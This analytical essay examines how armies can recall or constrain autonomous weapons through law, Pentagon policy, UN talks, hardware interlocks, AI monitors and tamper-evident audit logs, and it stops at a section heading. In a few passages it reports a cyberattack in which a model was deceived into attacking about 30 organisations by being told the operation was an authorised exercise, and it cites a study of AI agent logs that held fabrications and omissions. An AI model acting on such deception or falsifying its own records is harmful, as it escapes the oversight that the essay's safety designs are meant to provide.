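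On a broad reading, the duty to stop attacks also requires an army to keep the ability to do so, which rules out sending a weapon that nobody can stop. The wording gives this reading some support, because the neighbouring rules on checking targets and choosing weapons require only what is "feasible", while this one has no such limit. The duty would also protect few people if an army could avoid it by building weapons without a radio. The comparison with shells is weak for a weapon like the Harpy, because a great deal can change during the hours it spends searching, whereas a shell usually lands within a minute or two and the facts rarely change in that time.

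The narrow reading seems right about the paragraph itself, because nobody can cancel an attack that is beyond anyone's control. But another part of Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If an army has both Harpy and Harop munitions and wants to destroy a radar on the edge of a town where Harop's link is likely to work, the planners need a good reason to choose Harpy, which nobody can recall. If they have only Harpy, they may have to limit it to a smaller area or a shorter time, or delay the attack.

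Without this planning duty, the narrow reading would give armies a reason to leave out the link. An operator who sees a bus in Harop's video may have to abort the attack, but the soldiers who launched a Harpy would not, because they would never see the bus.

The word "apparent" is also hard to apply. A drone's software may classify a vehicle as a bus without sending the picture to anyone. The treaty binds states and the people who act for them, so it is doubtful whether anything has become apparent to someone with a duty to act. A careful army would program the drone to break off in that case, but people take this precaution before launch.

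The rule is easier to apply to a series of attacks. Suppose a brigade is launching 50 drones over six hours and learns from the tenth strike that the software confuses buses with troop carriers. The brigade can still hold back the drones it hasn't launched, and either reading of the rule requires it to do so, even if it cannot reach those already in the air.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not. The ICRC concluded in a 2005 study that the duty to cancel or suspend attacks is also part of customary law, which would bind these states too. But its version of the duty is to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The United States has criticised the study's methods. For American weapons, the Pentagon's policy is therefore at least as important as Article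 57.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not define that phrase.

The directive is more specific about time and area. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get new input from an operator before continuing. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the limit on area was new and that the Pentagon now "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography".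 But he adds that the older edition asked the military to "ensure" these results, a stricter demand than "sufficient confidence".

Unlike the rules on scattered land mines, the directive sets no maximum time, so a commander who intends a weapon to search a large area for nine hours can comply with it. The clause also does not help when a reason to stop arises while the weapon is still within its limits.

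Other passages come closer to requiring recall. Operators must have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This seems to cover a faulty drone in flight. But the Pentagon could argue that it meets the principle by grounding every drone of that type after the first bad strike, even though grounding them would not protect people from the drones already in the air. The principle covers only AI, so it might not apply to a munition that simply compares radar signals with a stored library.

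The clearest requirement for recall applies to weapons that the directive defines as operator-supervised. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the unofficial full text in AGORA's online archive of AI rules, says operators must be able to end such a weapon's attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. Patriot's automatic mode probably fits this definition, though its operators stopped neither of the mistaken shots in 2003.

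The directive gives the military an incentive to choose operator-supervised autonomous weapons but doesn't require it to. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they attack only equipment and have certain defensive roles, such as protecting a base from a mass missile attack.

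In the 2012 edition, this exemption applied only if people were in the same place as the weapon. According to Scharre, being there let them shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 edition dropped the condition, so the Pentagon no longer needs special approval to put a supervised missile-defence system on a ship with nobody aboard. If the link to that ship fails, no one is there to switch the system off by hand.

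For weapons that need senior approval, the officials check before fielding that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also check that someone will monitor it for changes in data, use or surroundings that could make it fail. These checks help the military withdraw a permission between missions more than they help it recall a weapon during one. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the directive's basic design requirements.

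The directive does not clearly cover a commander's change of mind. It requires designers to minimise the risk of unintended engagements, including those caused by jamming, but only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Suppose a jammed drone strikes a building half an hour after its commander withdrew the order. The commander intended the strike at launch but not at impact, and the definition does not specify which moment counts.

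The directive sets out an approval process for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, and its time and area clause lets a weapon comply by ending the attack on its own. Descriptions of the directive often make it sound stricter than this. AGORA summarises it as requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. A Pentagon official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

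### The update due in September

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gave Hegseth until 3 September to issue an update. No update appears to have been made public by early December, so it is unclear whether one exists or what it would change. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

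Under the memorandum, the update must respect the chain of command and military AI must remain controllable, but officials are also supposed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The senior reviews and the testing look more likely to be cut than the limits on time and area, because those limits give effect to what the commander intended and do little to delay a new weapon.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could weaken the safeguards that confine weapons to an area and allow people to end their attacks. He also warned that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might revoke US access to its bases or airspace, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an accident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June but had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the following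 week. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told the same outlet that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

Congress could require by law that people be able to stop an autonomous weapon. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and a way for people to intervene or terminate, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Read literally, this would rule out a munition like Harpy, which has no link to an operator. A law would also be harder to undo than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone. But Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law, and the House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon.

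### A person who monitors instead of starting the attack

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which covers how the armed forces choose what to fire at. Bloomberg revealed the changes in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future says that a human currently "initiates actions", and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

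This would put people on the loop instead of in it, so an attack would go ahead unless someone stopped it in time. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

The Pentagon did not dispute the quotations. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and said they came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That statement is compatible with the chapter if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future, but the Pentagon can also decide which decisions count as "critical" and so need a person. Outsiders can't easily check,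 because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

### Promises to disengage or deactivate

The Pentagon's principle about disengaging faulty systems also influenced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not.

Under the final text of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from November 2023, states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior". The first version, from February 2023, was firmer because it asked states to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate, rather than giving it only as an example. Neither version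 is legally binding, and both cover all military AI, from planning programs to armed drones.

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes much further. Since 2021 it has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For all others, it wants advance limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". To be timely, a command to stop the weapon must take effect before impact. The ICRC asks for both limits and supervision, so it doesn't treat either as a substitute for the other. But the supervision rule would be hard to apply to a ship's defences against fast missiles, where the time to abort may be too short for a person to act.

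In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China defined the weapons at issue as having at least five features, including "impossibility for termination", a complete lack of human control and an ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five, so a ban based on this definition would cover very little. A state could also exempt a weapon by adding an off switch, even one that would rarely work in combat.

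### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on "a set of elements" for a future instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, examines how the elements describe these weapons. They cover a system if it can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

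This description covers weapons that don't need human intervention, whether or not people can intervene. Both Mini Harpy, whose operator can abort at any stage, and the original Harpy would probably meet it.

Sari is mainly concerned about a phrase that defines the system as a combination of weapons and technology "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari thinks the new phrase is looser. In a large network, one sensor might find a target, a program elsewhere might confirm it and any of several weapons might fire, with different machines involved each time. It may then be impossible to say in advance what makes up the weapon system. This would also complicate any duty to deactivate it, because someone would have to know which machines to switch off and which ones other units still need.

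The agreed elements affirm that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That could mean an operator with a working abort button or a commander who set tight limits before launch.

Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down" and blames states including Russia and the United States. Among other things, the text lost its references to design and development, predictability and reliability. These matter for both ways of controlling a weapon, because engineers have to design in a recall link before anyone can use it, and a limit set in advance is useful only if the weapon keeps to it predictably.

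Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority of its 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

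### The November 2026 conference

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relying on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

Governments disagreed mainly about whether new obligations are necessary or existing humanitarian law is enough. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, which is a fair argument against repeating that ban in a new treaty. The argument is weaker for recall, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I leaves open whether an army must be able to stop a weapon after launching it. Two of the three opponents, the United States and Israel, have not joined that protocol.

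As a compromise, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which might be a binding protocol (reported by A News, a Turkish outlet). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

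The General Assembly could start negotiations without consensus, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has suggested going there as an alternative. A treaty made there would still bind only the states that joined, and Russia might stay out, as it did with the land mine treaty.

### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement he described. According to China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

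An agreement between the two largest military powers would be valuable, and Bessent's version seems to go further than the 2024 written pledge on nuclear weapons. But without a text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because a commander who launches a drone that nobody can recall is involved in the decision to attack, as were the Patriot crews of 2003.

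### Which duties need a working recall?

The table sorts these duties by whether an army could comply using only limits that people set before launch.

| Duty | Status | Are limits set in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack (Article 57) | Binding on parties to the protocol | Yes on the narrow reading, no on the broad one |
| Take feasible precautions when choosing weapons (Article 57) | Binding on parties to the protocol | Often, but not if a recallable weapon was a feasible and safer choice |
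| Stay within the intended time and area (Directive 3000.09) | US policy | Yes |
| Be able to disengage or deactivate faulty AI systems (Directive 3000.09) | US policy | Probably not, unless grounding the weapons between missions counts |
| Let operators end attacks by supervised weapons (Directive 3000.09) | US policy, for supervised weapons only | No |
| Provide a way to intervene or terminate (Senate draft) | Proposed US law | No |
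| Have safeguards against failures (Political Declaration) | Political promise | Probably, since deactivation is only an example |
| Ensure timely intervention and deactivation (ICRC) | Proposed treaty rule | No |
| Keep humans involved (Trump and Xi) | Reported, with no published text | Probably |

The duties that clearly require a working way to recall a weapon are either proposals or rules for one class of American weapons. Binding duties mostly require people to use whatever control they have.

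A legal duty of recall would also need to cover what happens when the link fails. If makers only had to install a link, a drone jammed one kilometre from its target would still meet the requirement, even though no one could call it back. Requiring the link to work until impact would let an enemy create safe zones by jamming, which armies would rarely accept. A workable rule would therefore have to combine a recall link with limits on time, area and targets that still apply when the link is lost.

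## What can hardware interlocks guarantee?

Limits on time, area and targets hold only if something on the weapon enforces them, and that is usually software. A hardware interlock can enforce a limit even when the software fails, because the action physically depends on it. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven's door breaks the circuit that powers the microwaves when the door opens, and no fault in the timer or keypad can close that circuit while the door is open.

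A software rule against attacking after ten o'clock often runs on the same computer as the instructions to attack, so a bug, a bad update or an intruder could disable it. A hardware interlock might be a switch in the detonator's wiring, with a separate clock that uses it to break the circuit at ten. The software can still order an attack after that, but no current reaches the detonator.

### The machine without the interlocks

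The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each into the beam, and the wrong combination could badly burn a patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

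The 11 machines AECL installed gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some patients and seriously injuring others. When the first patient told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was impossible. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. Less than a month later, the machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient. AECL again said an overdose was impossible, and the clinic put the machine back into service. Four days later it overdosed another patient.

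AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason for the figure.

The strongest evidence for interlocks comes from the Therac-20, the older machine. It contained the same software error that caused the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but Leveson and Turner found that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, and no one was injured. Accidents rarely provide a closer comparison, but this isn't a controlled experiment, because the two machines differed in other ways.

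A hardware interlock can protect people from a software bug that nobody has found. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine safe, and required a hardware interlock on its turntable. AECL, the manufacturer, also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. An official at the agency admitted that more software errors might remain, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe (Leveson and Turner).

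Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that thirty years after the accidents, engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, including in weapons. Where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it. If a weapon's main computer operates the switch to the detonator, the switch gives little protection against that computer.

### Fuzes

Munitions already contain interlocks to keep them from exploding in storage. Fowler (1999), an engineer at the US Navy's China Lake laboratory, explains the usual design in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*. A barrier between a small, sensitive detonator and the main explosive stops the shock if the detonator goes off early. The barrier moves aside only when the device has sensed launch conditions, such as a missile's acceleration, and the missile is a safe distance from the people who fired it. The Navy had put more than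 175,000 devices of one such family into service since 1957 without a safety failure.

A modern American fuze needs at least two independent safety features that respond to different conditions. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, Redington (2024), a US Army fuze engineer, lists the highest acceptable chances of a fuze arming by accident:

- one in 1,000,000 before launch
- one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the launch tube
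- one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance

Army reviewers assume in their calculations that software will fail about 100% of the time, so a design passes only if something other than software would still prevent an explosion.

These rules protect the people who store, carry and launch the weapon. Once the weapon is a safe distance away, the fuze is supposed to detonate it reliably, and a standard fuze cannot respond if the commander changes their mind.

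Designers could extend the idea to recall by building a barrier that closes again. Fowler warns against a design in which a spring pulls the barrier out and only a lock holds it in place, because a broken lock would arm the weapon. A recallable warhead could reverse this, with a spring that pushes the barrier in and an electromagnet that holds it out only while the weapon has valid permission. If the power failed or the permission expired, the barrier would close.

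Hardware interlocks make a weapon less reliable. Fowler writes that fuzes may have to work up to 99.5% of the time, and that making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable. A brief loss of power in the final dive would keep the weapon from exploding in an otherwise good attack.

### Flight termination

A flight termination system ends a flight instead of preventing an explosion. It lets a safety officer destroy a missile that goes off course on a test range. The missile carries a radio receiver, a battery and usually an explosive charge, all separate from the guidance system, so the officer can destroy it even if its main computer has failed. Officers destroyed a faulty Minuteman III over the Pacific this way.

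In its basic form, the system needs a signal to stop the missile, so an enemy can keep the missile flying by jamming the signal. Engineers can instead make the flight end when a steady signal disappears, but then jamming destroys the missile. This does little harm on a test range, where nobody is jamming and the sea below is empty. In combat, an enemy could use jamming as a defence.

### What two devices are worth

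Fowler points out that engineers cannot practically test whether a device fails less than once in a million times. They can show that it fails less than once in 1,000, and then use two. Suppose two interlocks guard a warhead, and a "demand" is any occasion when the software orders a forbidden attack. If each interlock fails on one demand in 1,000, and the failures are independent:

chance that both fail = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in 1,000,000

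But suppose a tenth of each device's failures have a cause that disables both, such as extreme heat:

shared failures = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

separate failures = 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0000008

chance that both fail ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000

The pair is now about 100 times more likely to fail, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third device hardly helps if the same heat would disable it too. The chance of both devices failing stays below two in a million only if no more than about one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause.

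A single cause that can defeat two safeguards is easy to overlook. Fowler gives the example of two mechanical locks that depend on the same housing. In another of Fowler's examples, an electronic fuze requires two separate signs of launch, but its circuits represent each as a simple voltage, so one stray current can imitate both. The Patriot batteries that seemed to confirm each other's false report in 2003 had a similar weakness.

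Calculated figures can give false confidence. After one Therac-25 accident, AECL blamed a small switch, changed it, and claimed to have made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed. A safety official at an American nuclear weapons laboratory wrote that the risks of an accidental detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", according to the National Security Archive.

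Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years. By 2017 it had lost no submarine in the programme.

The sum also covers only accidents. An enemy who learns how to defeat both devices can do so every time.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

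A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The idea came from a 1960 tour of NATO bases by members and advisers of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

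Agnew suggested an electronic lock. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of US forces. The government feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone mentally ill might try to fire one.

The military accepted the first reason more readily than the second. At a closed hearing that September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported locks where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but was wary of them on weapons that only Americans held. According to a transcript from the National Security Archive, he said that if the government rushed a device into service, "We can be disarmed in effect." He feared that losing a headquarters or communications would leave American forces with weapons that did not work. He had some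 reason to worry, because the committee had found a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Even the committee's chairman, who had supported the locks, thought they might cause needless delays on American ships.

In 1966 the British government's chief scientific adviser wanted firm technical control over the country's nuclear weapons, but the Royal Navy also resisted, arguing that its officers could be trusted. Four decades later, the defence ministry still called technical locks "not relevant" to its Trident submarines, because a launch needs the cooperation of key people in a crew of 150 (*Space Daily's Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*). A large crew is good protection against one rogue officer, but less so against a false order that the whole crew believes.

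### Eight zeros

A force can also defeat its own lock by giving the code to the people the lock is meant to restrain. Blair (2015), the former launch officer, writes that until 1977 Minuteman crews unlocked their missiles with a panel set to 00000000. Every crew knew the code, and the launch checklist included a step to confirm that the panel still showed it.

The Pentagon told Congress that the code 00000000 had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair replied with a 1973 manual that says the switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The checklist had no step for entering a different code before launch. He also quoted a 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, which describes a plan to remove the code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order.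 Blair's account seems much better supported than the Pentagon's denial.

The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep. A rule required two people to watch each other near nuclear weapons, and crews had been breaking it by napping for years. The new lock compensated for relaxing the rule. It gave real protection against an unauthorised launch, but the command also used it to justify removing another safeguard.

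### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Some limits are too complicated for a switch to enforce. Keeping a drone inside a boundary, for example, requires continually measuring its position and speed. For such limits, engineers can use run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller and switches control to a simple backup before the system reaches a dangerous state. They thoroughly verify the monitor and the backup, so they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right. American F-16 fighters have a system of this general kind, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

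Suppose an AI model steers a drone at 150 km/h (about 42 metres a second) straight towards the edge of its permitted area. In a 45-degree bank, the drone's turning radius is about 180 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the drone travels another 21 metres first:

distance needed = 180 + 21 ≈ 200 metres

The monitor must therefore take over at least 200 metres before the boundary, and earlier in a strong tailwind. It needs the drone's true position, but no information about why the model chose that course. An enemy may falsify the position it receives by interfering with satellite navigation.

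*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a more ambitious monitor for AI systems. The AI proposes an action, and a separate evaluator scores the action's safety. The evaluator also estimates how uncertain the score is and whether reviewers have checked enough similar cases. An enforcement program then allows the action, blocks it, returns it for revision or refers it to a person. This could cover far more situations than a boundary check, but the evaluator's predictions are much harder to verify than a comparison between a position and a line on a map.

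### Permission outside the model

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli applies similar reasoning to military AI. He starts with a cyberattack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. The attackers presented the operation to the company's model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. A safeguard inside a model can fail when the model does, because both depend on the same false information.

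Oktenli would therefore put the decision about permission in a separate mechanism at the point of action, and preferably anchor it in hardware that the model does not control. On a loitering munition, this could work as follows:

1. The model proposes an attack, but has no direct connection to the firing circuit.
2. A separate controller checks whether a valid authorisation covers the attack.
3. If the attack could cause irreversible harm, for example near protected civilian infrastructure, the controller asks a person to approve it.
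4. If approval does not arrive within a set time, the firing circuit stays open and the attack does not happen.

For less serious actions, such as moving to get a better view, the model could proceed alone. The army would not need to understand how the model works, which is useful when a private company built it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) has a similar rule that a model's output should never directly trigger the use of force.

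Even where defaulting to inaction is safe, this mechanism cannot guarantee that the weapon attacks the right target. Simple hardware can check a digital signature, a clock and perhaps a position, but it cannot distinguish a bus from a troop carrier. If an enemy causes the model to misidentify a bus as a troop carrier, a person who sees only the model's description may approve the attack. An interlock that is working correctly would then let the weapon kill the passengers.

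As Oktenli acknowledges, checking actions one at a time also misses the gradual harm that Sahoo's irreversibility budget is meant to limit. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) calls software that checks an AI agent's every request against fixed rules a "genuine guarantee at the boundary it governs". But a request can still satisfy the rules when the evidence behind it is out of date. A drone might have a valid signature, be in the right area and have ten minutes left on its authorization, yet be relying on an hour-old photograph of the target. *Trust Is Not a Score* would add a second veto that considers the whole task.

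People should also write the permissions themselves. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading AI models had to work out which permissions a task required. The models left out some necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones, including sensitive ones.

### Who holds the key

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes licences that AI chips would enforce. Each licence names a model, a maximum amount of computing and a period of use, and the chip will not exceed the maximum. The hardware can also help prove which model ran and how much computing it used. It cannot determine whether the model did harm, so people have to judge that before they renew the licence.

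Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority. That could be a regulator, or a group of representatives who must sign together. The same is true of a weapon that needs signed permission to attack. If one officer holds the key, the interlock cannot protect against that officer's mistakes. If the manufacturer holds it, the manufacturer can disable the weapon, which would probably conflict with the US ban on outside off switches. Requiring several signatures reduces the risk of misuse but brings back the always/never dilemma, because a headquarters may lose one of the signatories in the first hour of a war.

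A thief or an enemy may also obtain the key and use it to authorise attacks, if it grants permission, or to disarm the force, if it withdraws permission. Using separate keys for the two functions would at least prevent a single theft from allowing both.

Crews may defeat an interlock without a key. If an interlock keeps disarming drones under jamming and this makes the unit lose fights, someone will probably try to wire around it. Makers can design the weapon to stop working if anyone tampers with it, as they did with some nuclear weapons. However, drone units often modify their equipment in the field and might refuse to use a drone they could not repair. An interlock that rarely blocks a legitimate attack may therefore protect more people than a stricter one that soldiers remove.

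Even if nobody bypasses an interlock, it can block only the next action. The circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 shut off the beam after one pulse. That much radiation was tolerable, but the harm from a drone's first strike may not be.

### Restraints on people

The same devices could block attacks that people order. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2016) argues that an informed human decision might be necessary but not sufficient for a lawful killing. A person and an automatic system could each be able to block an attack. The system might stop a weapon from firing at the mapped location of a hospital, for instance, or deactivate a small munition if it detected someone the size of a child.

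Smith worries that demands for human control will make such restraints harder to adopt, because people tend to value their own discretion over other people's safety. For example, most cars have no device that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, although such devices could save many lives. He also acknowledges the main objection, that a restraint could fail to recognise a threat and leave a soldier unable to fire in self-defence. This is a strong argument against putting a restraint on a rifle, but a much weaker one against putting it on a guided bomb that a headquarters has spent a day planning to drop.

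It can also be hard to distinguish restraining an attack from starting one. Smith points out that a Harpy's search for radars could count as an automated attack, or as the machine limiting a human attack on the whole area to the radars in it. An army could therefore describe almost any autonomous weapon as a restraint on its users.

Finally, Smith expects people to order attacks more readily if they think a machine will block the unlawful ones. Suppose an officer stops 90% of unlawful attacks and an automatic restraint blocks 90% of the rest, so 1% get through. If the officer comes to rely on the restraint and stops only half, 5% get through, which is still fewer than the 10% the officer alone would have missed. But if the officer also considers twice as many doubtful attacks, as many unlawful ones get through as before the army installed the restraint.

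## What can audit trails add?

After a weapon hits the wrong target, the army that used it has to find out whether the fault lay in the software, the intelligence or someone's orders before it can decide what to withdraw. An interlock is little help here because it only blocks or permits an action. An audit trail can show what went wrong if it holds enough detail and investigators have reason to trust it.

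### What a record should contain

Suppose a drone with permission to attack troop carriers hits a bus. To reconstruct the attack, investigators would need to know:

- what the drone's sensors recorded, and how accurate its position was
- which version of the software and target library it was running
- its permission state at that moment, and when each permission was due to expire
- who granted, renewed or withdrew those permissions
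- what the software proposed, how confident it was, and whether anyone overrode it
- what the drone then did, and at what time

*SecODD* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defences, calls for most of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the log should preserve the whole chain of delegation as it stood at the time. If a division delegated to a brigade and the brigade to a platoon leader, a log that names only the platoon leader leaves out two of those responsible.

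The times in an audit trail have to be exact. If a commander withdraws permission at 14:00 and the drone attacks at 14:01, investigators need to know when the order left headquarters, when it reached the drone and when the software applied it. If the drone's clock ran two minutes slow, its log would show the attack at 13:59, before the order.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that a system should record each event as it happens, rather than reconstruct it later. A timed recording of the Patriot crew's display, for example, would probably settle how long they had to decide before they shot down the Tornado.

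The log has to record what the weapons do as well as the orders they receive. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for AI agents, records every authorisation decision, but its log cannot show whether other systems complied. A similar log for weapons could contain a valid order to stop but no record of the attack that followed.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each autonomous military system together with the exact state of its model and tying the weapon's legal review to that state. Investigators could then check whether the drone that hit the bus was running the software that lawyers had reviewed or a later update.

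### How a log can reveal tampering

A unit that has killed civilians may be tempted to edit its log. Engineers make this detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can practically find a second piece of data that gives the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses hashes to link the entries in a log of AI agents' actions:

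1. The recorder numbers each new entry.
2. It calculates a hash from the entry's contents, its number and the hash of the previous entry, and stores the result with the entry.
3. To check the log, an inspector recalculates every hash from the beginning.
4. If someone has changed entry 40, its stored hash no longer matches. If they replaced that hash too, entry 41 no longer fits, because its own hash depends on the old one.

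Someone who controls the whole log can still change entry 40 and recalculate all the hashes that follow. They can also delete the last 20 entries, because the shorter log is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI that designs DNA, describes both weaknesses in its own log. Such tampering can be detected if the log's owner regularly gives the latest hash and the number of entries to a second party, who keeps them out of the owner's reach. If a brigade sent these to an outside inspector every evening, it could not secretly change or delete any entry made before then, and the inspector would learn nothing about the entries' contents.

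A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals, and its guarantees cover only the events that reach the recorder. A hash chain also cannot correct a false entry. If the software recorded the bus as a troop carrier, the hashes can only show whether someone changed that entry later.

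An army could find some omissions by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If a depot issued 50 armed drones and 45 came back, the log should show what happened to the other five. The army could also have the drone and its control station each keep a signed copy of their messages. According to *AUDITA* (2026), an older system called PeerReview used signed messages and outside witnesses to link a detected fault to the machine responsible and to clear other machines of false accusations. An operator could similarly use the signed messages to prove that they sent an order to abort.

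Few designers of AI agents protect the agents' records against tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any such protection.

### How long it takes to see a fault

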